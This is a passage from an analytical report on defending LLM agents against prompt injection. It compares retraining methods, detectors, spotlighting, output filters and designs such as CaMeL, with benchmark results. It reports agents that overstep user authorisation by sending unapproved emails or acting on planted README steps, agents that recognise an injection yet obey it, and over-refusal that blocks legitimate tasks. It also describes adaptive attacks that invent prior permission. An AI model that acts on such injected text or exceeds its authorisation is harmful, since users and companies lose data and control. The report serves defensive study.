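SecPO checks whether the model gives the right answer but doesn't train it to consider why that answer is right. RETA, introduced in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trains an agent to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request. That request stays the same however many times an attacker rewords an injection.

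RETA also trains an attacking model, but against a frozen copy of the original agent, so the attacker never faces the improved defender. In a pilot, He and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for success. It kept producing variations on two patterns, and the agent trained on them became slightly worse at resisting one unfamiliar kind of attack, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. OpenAI had much the same problem with a single defender, and the pilot suggests that many practice attacks are of little use without variety. After the pilot, He and colleagues added a reward for strategies that earlier attacks did not cover.

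Across six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, the average success rate against a small Qwen model was 2.9% after RETA and 12.5% after Meta-SecAlign. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 3.75% and 5.0%, a difference of three successful attacks out of 240. These rates are lower than SecPO's, but the tests are not comparable. In SecPO's tests on text tasks, attacks on the same Llama model after Meta-SecAlign succeeded between 84.6% and 95.1% of the time. In RETA's tests on Llama, attacks succeeded only 14.2% of the time without any defence, which left little room to show an improvement.

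In some failures, the agent's reasoning correctly described an instruction as untrustworthy, but the agent carried it out anyway. In others, the agent rejected information that the user's task required. Under adaptive attack, the small Qwen model completed 55.8% of users' tasks with this reasoning, compared with 69.2% after Meta-SecAlign. The extra reasoning also makes every step slower.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require searching for attacks. Developers run the original model on a clean prompt and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last few tokens before it begins to answer. They then give the model being trained the same prompt with an injection added, and adjust its weights to bring its activations at those tokens closer to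 the recorded ones. Like SecPO, activation consistency training uses the original model's behaviour on clean input as the standard, but it compares activations instead of answers, so developers don't have to generate long passages of reasoning as training data.

Shah and colleagues trained models on only 500 fixed injections and 500 harmless prompts. Static attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model then succeeded less than 3% of the time, but an attacker trained against the defended model succeeded in 59.3% of cases when given eight attempts, down from 96.3%. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 100% to 37.0%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 83.1% to 74.9%. For a small Gemma model from Google, the training made almost no difference against the adaptive attacker.

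The injection tests covered only single exchanges, without agents or tools, so they are weaker evidence than SecPO's results for a company that handles email through an agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded often, which suggests that a model trained with a better target still needs better attacks to practice against.

### Who can do this training

A company that uses a closed model, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude, has to rely on its maker for all of this training and can only ask how the model did in adaptive tests.

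A company that runs an open model and employs machine learning engineers could retrain the model on SecPO's saved attacks. This takes seven hours on eight rented chips, which many hospitals and banks could afford. A larger technical team could also run the full search, as the Berkeley researchers did. Only the largest developers could realistically train an attacker alongside the defender on OpenAI's scale. Chen and colleagues consider even a modest version almost infeasible for anyone else, although RETA shows that a university team can train an attacker against a small, frozen model.

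Besides training the model, the company has to make its software mark every piece of text as trusted or untrusted, because SecPO doesn't teach the model to work this out. The company would also need to test the trained model with adaptive attacks and repeat the process when it moved to a new model. If it also fine-tuned the model on its own correspondence, it would have to test again afterwards. Shah and colleagues say it is unclear whether their protection survives further fine-tuning, and there is no obvious reason to assume that SecPO's does.

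A company without such engineers could download a model that someone else has retrained. A compressed version of the SecPO Qwen model runs on a single high-end consumer graphics card and resisted every attack in two static tests. But the company would again depend on a supplier, this time one with no contract to fix problems. The model might also be less capable. On AgentDyn, GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% of the tasks and the retrained Qwen model 71.7%, though with only 60 tasks the difference is uncertain.

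For the customer service assistant, being able to test the model matters more than being able to train it. The SecPO and Meta-SecAlign models both look secure on static tests, so a company that retrains a model but cannot attack it competently could not tell which kind of result it had. Such a company would do better to choose a supplier whose model has held up against adaptive attacks by someone else.

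## What retraining leaves unsolved

In DTaP, 140 of the 1,838 attacks still succeeded against the SecPO version of Qwen. Chen and colleagues examined these attacks and the seven that succeeded against the model on AgentDojo, and found that the planted text often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task.

In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a Python installation to fix a failing feature. The project's README, a file of notes that comes with the software, included a claim that the project's tests also required new code based on MD5, an outdated security method. The agent repaired the installation, then wrote and ran the weak code.

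The agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so someone who checked only whether the task was finished would have missed more than half of them.

### Attacks that fit the task

An injection can fail for reasons that have little to do with security. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a model that rejects an instruction as illegitimate and one that ignores it because it doesn't fit the current task. For example, an agent halfway through another job may ignore an order to forward emails because that would be a different kind of action. A test that only counts failed attacks credits the model in both cases, but an attacker can avoid the mismatch by relating the injected instruction to the user's task.

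Real attacks have come to resemble ordinary business messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. It read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring and claimed that the reader's AI assistant was already authorized to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about hiring, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

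An attack may not need an instruction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a false bug report that leads an agent to conclude, by its own reasoning, that it should download a particular package. SecPO trains a model to disregard tasks planted in its data, but this report contains only a false statement. The agent can't simply ignore bug reports, because it has to act on the true ones.

The researchers describe a harder goal, getting a model to follow an instruction in outside text only when it is consistent with what the user asked for. They warn against confusing relevance with authorisation. The README's extra step was relevant to the repair, but the user had never approved it. Nobody yet knows how to train a model to make this distinction reliably.

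### When a false claim looks the same as a true one

There may be a limit to how well any model can resist prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate work.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a doctor may send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department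 has approved it.

1. Paying the refund is right if the head of department approved it and wrong otherwise.
2. The agent has only the email's word for this, plus whatever it is able to check.
3. An attacker can write the same sentence. If the agent cannot check it, the agent has exactly the same information in the honest case and the dishonest one.
4. The agent must therefore have the same probability of paying in both cases. Call this probability p.
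5. If the claim is false, the agent wrongly pays with probability p. If the claim is true, it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p.

The two error rates add up to 100%, so any change that lowers one raises the other by the same amount, and at least one is always 50% or more. At the extremes, an agent either pays all such claims, including every false one, or rejects them all, including every true one.

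The paper's formal version covers any action a. Let w⁺ be a situation in which the action is appropriate and w⁻ one in which an attacker has made it look appropriate. O(w) is everything the agent knows in situation w, including the results of any checks, and π(o, a) is the probability that it takes action a when it knows o. If O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), then

π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1

The first term is the chance of carrying out the attack, and the second is the chance of blocking legitimate work.

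This proof doesn't depend on how an LLM works. It would apply equally to a clerk who had the same email and no way to phone the head of department. It differs from David C's objection that LLMs have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because a model that made that distinction perfectly would still have to decide whether to believe the email.

The result is also narrower than the paper's title might suggest, because it covers only cases in which the true and false versions look identical to the agent. It does not show that every workflow contains such cases, though Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

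A further, informal argument concerns attackers who don't lie about permission. An email might urge the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting for days and may leave. Confirming would serve the user's interests if this were true, but an attacker could make the same appeal falsely.

### Tests on an email assistant

To test how current models handle claims of permission, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair contained a claim that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply. The other contained only a neutral request, such as a note that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked for a task such as a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to either email. The table shows how often it replied.

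| Model | Replied to the neutral email | Replied to the email claiming permission |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign, trained from the same model | 85.1% | 88.2% |

The original model overstepped the user's request about half the time, and the retrained one did so more than four times in five, whether or not the email contained the false claim. The claim raised the rate by only about four percentage points for the original model and three for the retrained one. The operator's instructions to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first, probably contributed to the overstepping.

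Retraining made the assistant much more likely to send a reply that nobody had authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that Meta-SecAlign may have learned to resist only text that looks like an injection, or that its training assumed outside text should never lead to action. Either could explain why the training didn't help, but neither clearly explains why it made the model more likely to reply without authorisation.

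Another test used 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public contest. The assistant had to summarise emails and raise an alert about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but the original flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign only 54.6%, probably because the correct answers in Meta-SecAlign's training examples never mention the planted text. SecPO uses the same kind of answer and could have the same effect. A company that relied on its assistant to report attacks might then hear about fewer of them, even while the assistant resisted them.

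The most successful attack in the paper was adaptive. The target was an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the attacker was another copy of the same model with access to the assistant's standing instructions. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker made three separate series of up to 15 attempts, revising its email after each failure with advice from a third LLM. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

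Revision accounts for only part of that increase, because the attacker's first email already succeeded 61.4% of the time. The attacker most often invented an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. In one case, the assistant identified the claim of permission in the original email as a likely injection in its reasoning, but after reading the revised version it described the invented permission as something the user had "explicitly stated".

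The attacks also worked on other companies' models without further changes. The best emails written for Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. All of these models now have successors, which may do better. An attack counted as successful if it produced any email, even an unwanted confirmation, which is much less serious than a leak of customer records.

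The researchers also told the attacker to use only persuasion, without inventing quotations or prior agreements. This rarely worked against Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded in 79.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke these rules, so that figure is weak evidence of how well persuasion alone works.

### How much the argument rules out

A company can often avoid the dilemma by checking the claim outside the model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and mention verifying the sender's identity cryptographically, asking the user and searching the company's records. But they reply that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of stories, and each check covers only some of them.

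This reply is weaker for a workflow with only a few dangerous actions, because the company can check each action directly instead of judging the story behind the request. A refund system, for example, can look up the order and the approval, whatever the email claims. A program could also have checked the invented messages that fooled Sonnet 4.6 by searching the user's sent mail for them. Checking is harder when the harm lies in the content of an ordinary reply to a customer, because no database records whether a particular sentence should go to a particular customer.

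Some people argue that it is good enough for attacks to succeed rarely, even if they can't be eliminated. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder suggested that it might have solved prompt injection in the browser, and Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". OpenAI had been less hopeful the previous December, writing that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). These views are compatible, because an attack can be possible and still almost never work.

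The proof doesn't establish how often an agent will meet a claim it cannot check, or how many of those claims will be false. Whether a small risk is acceptable depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly refusing a true request costs a company $50 in staff time, while paying a false one costs $88,000, the amount on the fraudulent invoices in October's campaign. Automatic payment would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 1,760 unverifiable requests were false. Acting on an unverified claim would usually be sensible when confirming a meeting, where a mistake does little harm.

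However, attackers decide how many false requests arrive, and they will send more if the requests are paid. A low success rate is also reassuring only if the tests included the right attacks. Sonnet 4.6 resisted all but one of the unrevised emails but failed in nearly every scenario once the attacker adapted. A buyer should therefore ask whether a maker's figures cover attacks that involve false claims about what the user has approved.

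OpenAI has compared prompt injection to online scams, which also keep changing and still fool people. In a later article on resisting injection, OpenAI gives the example of a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so it sets rules and uses software that limits the size of refunds and flags likely phishing. OpenAI recommends that companies give an agent the same controls a person in its position would have.

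The Decoder objects to comparing prompt injection with scams, because people can learn to recognise scams, whereas OpenAI has to find a technical fix for prompt injection. It also argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. But developers can train models to resist prompt injection, and SecPO and GPT-5.6 show that this helps.

A more important difference is that every customer of an LLM uses copies of the same model. A fraudster who has talked one clerk into a refund has to start again with the next, while an email that works on one company's assistant may work on thousands. The attacker can also practise on a private copy, which won't retain the earlier attempts or alert anyone to them. The comparison with employees is a good reason to give agents the same limits, but not to accept the same error rate, because attackers can repeat an agent's errors so easily.

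### Refusing legitimate work

A model that distrusts outside text too much will fail at tasks that depend on it. For example, a checkout page may say that the customer must log in first, and an agent that ignores this cannot buy anything. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, note that most injection tests contain almost no helpful instructions of this kind, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction in outside text. In AgentDojo, one of these tests, only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads.

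The AgentDyn test has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and everyday administration. The tasks average about seven steps, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party that the agent has to find while working.

Chen and colleagues ran several models on these tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 42 of the 60 (70.0%), Qwen3.6-27B without any defence completed 43 (71.7%), and GPT-5.5 completed 50 (83.3%). The researchers found that excessive refusals were a substantial cause of Opus 5's failures. With so few tasks, the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 could partly be luck, but one would expect a leading commercial model like Opus 5 to do clearly better than a small open model like Qwen3.6-27B.

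A model can resist attacks without refusing legitimate requests too often. The SecPO version of Qwen also completed 43 tasks, and none of AgentDyn's 560 static attack cases succeeded against it. However, to complete these tasks, an agent generally has to act on instructions it finds in outside text, and the README attack succeeded by looking like another helpful instruction.

Li and colleagues found that attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model succeeded 9.0% of the time on this test, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, an easier test. They judged that it balanced safety and usefulness better than the other defences they tested. It completed 55.0% of the tasks when there was no attack, while the Llama model it was trained from completed only 10.0%. Training against injection is unlikely to have made the model five times as capable, so a difference in how the two models called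 their tools seems a more likely explanation.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests from its own users can similarly make it refuse legitimate ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, on cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate requests.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers fine-tuned several open models on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. Afterward, some models still used their tools for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. A small Llama model did so for only 80.7%, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using their tools for harmless requests altogether. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give different results. But the experiment shows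 why a company should test a model on ordinary work after any retraining, including work that the training examples didn't cover.

### Text with the wrong label

SecPO and Meta-SecAlign protect a model only if the company's software correctly marks which text to trust. Chen and colleagues say the right choice is clear in most real cases, and give an email from someone the user knows as an example of trusted text. But an email can falsely appear to come from a known sender, and the phishing emails in Varonis's test, described earlier, supposedly came from a team leader. If the software had trusted them because of the name, SecPO's training would not have applied.

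One message can also contain requests that need different treatment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwarded an email from an outside contact and asked the assistant for two things. One was an internal job the assistant was allowed to do, such as updating a tracker. The other was to send the outside contact a message that the user had not approved. There was no attacker, but the assistant still sent the outside message in 65 of the 100 scenarios when it ran on GPT-5.2, in 34 with GPT-5.4 and in six with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

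When the user added that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A clear instruction from the user can therefore help where a single label for the whole message would not. But if the instruction is too broad, the assistant will hold back replies the user would have been happy to send.

Add-ons and stored notes are harder to label as trusted or untrusted, because their purpose is to tell the agent what to do. If the software marks an add-on as untrusted, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text might not use it. If the software marks it as trusted, a poisoned add-on has the same authority as the user.

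Even a correct label is no guarantee, because the style of a passage can override its role marker, as Ye and colleagues found.

### Exposures that injection training does not address

Retraining may also fail to remove data the model has memorised. Unlearning is retraining meant to make a model behave as though it had never seen particular data. It is easier to train a model to refuse to give out a customer's account number, but the number may remain in the weights, and a differently worded request could still extract it. Unlearning is also hard to confirm, because a request the testers didn't try might still extract the number. Static injection tests are weak evidence for the same reason.

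A company that did its own fine-tuning can remove the customer's record more dependably by deleting it from the examples, returning to the copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and training again. With a small model and a modest set of examples, this might take less than an hour. The company cannot do the same for data that the model's maker used in the original training.

Poisoned training data is hard to counter with adversarial training. SecPO's search improves its attacks by building on near misses, but a phrase close to a hidden trigger may do no better than a random guess, which would leave the search nothing to build on. Once someone has found the trigger, developers can train the model to behave normally when it appears. By then, they may also be able to find and remove the poisoned examples and train again from a clean copy.

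Fine-tuning by the company can weaken protection that the maker has added, because it changes the same weights. For example, if the company fine-tuned the customer service assistant on past correspondence, in which staff usually did what customers asked, the model would learn to act on requests in incoming email. This is close to the opposite of what SecPO teaches. The company could try to counter this by mixing SecPO's saved attacks into its own examples, but it would have to repeat the adaptive tests to find out whether that had worked.

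Retraining might help more with agents that exceed their authorisation when no attacker is present. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle one kind of request from a particular person, who then asked for something else. In some cases the new request was destructive or would have leaked data. With no earlier exchanges to learn from, the agents carried out the new request 29.9% to 36.2% of the time. After handling some legitimate requests from the same person, the rate fell to 7.0% for Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. The researchers propose training models on pairs of situations that look alike but differ in what the user has authorised. This would address the weakness directly, whereas Meta-SecAlign's training made unauthorised replies more common.

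Retraining changes only the model, so it cannot correct excess permissions or change how a supplier handles data, which depends on the supplier's contract and systems. A company can avoid sending text to a model supplier by running an open model on its own machines, but this doesn't require retraining.

| Exposure | Effect of retraining | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and hijacked tools caused by planted commands | Large reduction in the best tests | Depends on strong practice attacks and correct labels |
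| Planted text that looks like part of the task | Some reduction | A false claim can look the same as a true one |
| Poisoned add-ons | Little, if the software treats the add-on as trusted | The agent is supposed to follow add-ons |
| Agents that overstep with no attacker | Could help if the examples teach the limits of a user's permission | Meta-SecAlign's training made unauthorised replies more common |
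| Memorised company data | Can make the model less likely to repeat it | The data may remain in the weights |
| Poisoned training data | Probably little while the trigger is unknown | The search for attacks has no near misses to build on |
| The company's own fine-tuning | May undo the maker's protection | The company has to repeat the security tests |
| Excess permissions, and retrieval that ignores file permissions | None | The fault is in the access settings |
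| Staff pasting secrets into outside services | None | The employee has already sent the text |
| Supplier's handling of data | None | Depends on the contract and the supplier's systems |

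## Security tools that work around the model

Retraining cannot correct a company's file permissions, and even a well-trained model may treat a false claim in an email as true. Companies can add tools that inspect outside text before the model reads it, check what the model writes, or limit the actions its output can trigger. These tools cost money, take time or make the model less useful, and several of them work much less well against an attacker who adapts to them.

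### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that tries to recognise malicious text before or after the LLM handles it. For the customer service assistant, the detector would scan each incoming email and hold back any that looked like an attack.

The simplest detectors block a list of known phrases. David C warns against relying on them, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) combined a phrase list with an LLM that looked for injection attempts. Their attacker, another LLM, revised its attacks based on the replies and got past both checks after 39 rounds of ten attempts. In one example, a term in the attack led to a refusal but a near-synonym did not, so the attacker built on the near-synonym.

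Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. A classifier gives each text a score, and the company blocks texts that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate mail.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless texts blocked as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

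Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's detectors on their 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair were identical except that one falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59, which means that it would score a random email with the false claim higher than a random email without it about 59% of the time. The original Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than chance.

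This was a very hard test because the emails contained none of the stock phrases that such detectors are trained to recognise. A detector that receives only the email also cannot check a claim of permission, however well it detects cruder attacks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more conventional attacks. It used AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel tasks, first with the standard static attack and then with an adaptive one, in which an LLM revised each injection over six rounds based only on how often earlier versions had worked. The table shows the results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model that is easy to hijack.

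| Detector | Tasks completed without an attack | Static attack success rate | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the static one because its text had to differ from every attack it started with. Prompt Guard 2 made little difference to either attack. PIGuard stopped every static attack but not the adaptive ones. It also removed harmless text that the agent needed, so the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. DataFilter, which uses an LLM to delete suspected instructions, hardly affected the agent's work but let through a third of the adaptive attacks. The adaptive search ran for only six rounds, compared with 800 attempts in SecPO's tests, so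 a persistent attacker would probably do better against all of these detectors.

Detectors also helped less when users gave vague requests. When the user specified the action and all its details, such as a new address to record, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time. When the user told the agent to do whatever a file or web page said, such as every item on a to-do list, they succeeded 54.2% of the time. An attacker can then write the injection as another ordinary item, so a detector has little to recognise. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases, but ProtectAI and DataFilter showed the same pattern.

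Even an accurate detector can create a lot of work when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. A company that receives 10,000 emails a month, ten of them malicious, would have to check about 109 flagged emails, of which only nine would be attacks. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

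### Marking untrusted text

Software can also mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, a method Microsoft's researchers call spotlighting. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three versions, each with a warning in the operator's instructions not to obey the marked text. Delimiting puts a marker at the start and end of a document. Datamarking puts a special character between its words. Encoding rewrites the document in a form such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

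The researchers planted injections in 1,000 documents. Each injection told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents, a warning alone made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero.

Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tasks. With encoding, the same model performed much worse because it often misread the encoded text, but GPT-4 handled it well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

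An attacker who learns a fixed delimiter can imitate it, so Hines and colleagues suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, a single guess is right with probability 1/N^k, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. But an attacker may not need to guess, because nothing forces the model to ignore marked text.

Spotlighting was much less effective in a later test by Ma and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini. It reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks only from 52.4% to 46.8%, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 66.7% to 59.6%. The attacks were harder than those in Microsoft's keyword test, and the marking method may also have differed.

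Shi and colleagues inserted markers every eight characters into emails that Gemini read. They suggest that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of familiar attack phrases, and they expected the method to do poorly against attacks in some languages. If they are right, the markers disrupt particular wordings but don't teach the model to keep track of where text came from.

Hines and colleagues compare the underlying problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Hackers imitated the tones to make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but current LLMs have no such channel. Microsoft uses spotlighting as one layer of protection, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The others include a detector called Prompt Shields and FIDES, a system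 that controls where information can flow.

### Checking the output

A company can also check the model's answer before anyone receives it. Deep and colleagues put three invented secrets, including an access token, in the operator's instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another copy of the model try to extract them. They ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine set-ups. Two of the set-ups included an output filter, ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from those instructions.

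The phrase list and the four defences that gave the model better instructions all failed within 300 rounds when used alone. Security rules in the prompt lasted 49 rounds, for example, and repeating them at both ends lasted 277. The two set-ups with the output filter leaked nothing. The researchers count 15,000 attacks in those tests, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000.

An output filter has an advantage because no attacker can persuade a program that compares strings to ignore a match. But this test could hardly have produced a different result, because the scoring program also looked for exact matches with the secrets, the chatbot's name or seven consecutive words of the instructions. The filter had already blocked almost everything the scoring program would have counted. If the model had spelled out the token letter by letter or encoded it, both programs would have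 missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

The researchers also claim that the output filter was the only defence that held, but this understates how well the other defences worked together. With all of them combined and no filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, where one complete secret counts for 0.30, so the scoring program detected no complete secrets. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a security testing company that the paper recommends.

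An output filter works well for secrets that are short, fixed and known in advance, such as an access key. Even then, it is safer to keep the key out of the prompt and let separate software use it. A filter is little help with a diagnosis or the terms of a contract, because the model can reveal them in other words. A program can easily recognise account numbers, but customers may need to see their own, so the program also has to check whose number it is. A filter that searches for secrets will not stop the assistant from promising a refund it has no authority to give.

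### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers will sometimes hijack the model. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

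| Design | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The LLM picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action, if the text is in the request itself | Any request that the list doesn't cover |
| Plan, then execute | The LLM fixes its steps before the agent reads outside text | Change the content that the steps handle | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads |
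| Map-reduce | A separate LLM reads each document and returns something simple, such as a number | Falsify the result for its own document | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | One LLM has tools but never reads outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify what the second LLM returns | Tasks where the first LLM must react to the text |
| Code, then execute | The LLM writes a complete program for the task before the agent reads outside text | Change the content that the program handles | Tasks that the LLM cannot program in advance |
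| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the LLM writes its answer | Influence an earlier step, such as a database search | Answers that respond to details of the request |

A CV tool could use the map-reduce design, with a separate LLM reading each CV and returning only a few predefined facts, such as years of experience. A dishonest candidate could still inflate their own score but could not lower anyone else's. The recruiter could no longer have one LLM write a free-form comparison of the best candidates.

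CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is a code-then-execute design. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL combines the dual LLM design with tags, called capabilities, that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. These tags are related to the capabilities that Hardy proposed for the confused compiler. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe.

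1. The first LLM, which has seen only this request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads today's calendar, asks a second LLM to format the entries, and emails the result to John Doe.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The first LLM never sees the calendar.
3. The second LLM formats the entries. It has no tools, so it cannot carry out an instruction hidden in a stranger's calendar invitation.
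4. The interpreter tags each piece of data. John Doe's address came from the user, while the formatted schedule came partly from outsiders' invitations.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the action and the tags against a policy. The policy might allow the email only if the address came from the user and John Doe may read every entry.

The hidden instruction cannot add a step or a recipient, but it can still change what the email says. If the user had asked the assistant to use an address from an incoming email, the address itself would be untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the address keeps its untrusted tag after the second LLM extracts it, so a policy can block the email.

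The tags are especially relevant to the customer service assistant, because its replies go to the person who may be attacking it. The attacker only needs to get private data into the reply, not change who receives it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this, since a hidden instruction could make the assistant find extra information and conceal it in the reply. A CaMeL policy could block any reply that draws on a file the customer isn't allowed to read, but it would also block some useful replies, because staff often answer customers' questions from internal documents.

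CaMeL depends on the company writing the right policies. *SoK* (2026) lists other limits, including the assumption that the user's request is trustworthy. Several permitted transfers can add up to a leak, and outsiders may be able to infer private information, for example from whether a step took place. CaMeL is also much slower than detectors or spotlighting. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the extra calls to the second LLM and to writing programs and rewriting them after errors.

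### The work that strict designs lose

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL as comparatively modest, and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Ma and colleagues found a large drop. The table compares CaMeL with Progent, which applies least privilege, the principle of giving a system only the data and powers that its task requires. Progent derives a policy from the user's request and enforces it whenever the agent uses a tool (*Evolution Under Fire*, 2026). The attack success rates in the table are for Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack, over 389 cases.

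| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With Progent | With CaMeL | Attack success rate, no defence | With Progent | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
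| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agents completed between about a third and three-fifths fewer tasks. DeepSeek's model completed the most tasks without a defence but lost the most percentage points with CaMeL, so more capable models did not reliably lose less. Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how well the model resists attacks by itself. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL reduced the number of successful attacks from seven to two, but the agent completed 23 of the 57 tasks instead of 40. CaMeL might have looked more worthwhile against a stronger attacker.

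Progent seems to offer the better trade-off here, but it did badly on AgentDyn, where agents have to act on instructions they find during a task. The GPT-4o-mini agent completed 28 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks without a defence and only four with Progent. With ROPE, which tracks where data came from as CaMeL does, the agent completed 26, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. Ma and three of the other AutoDojo researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

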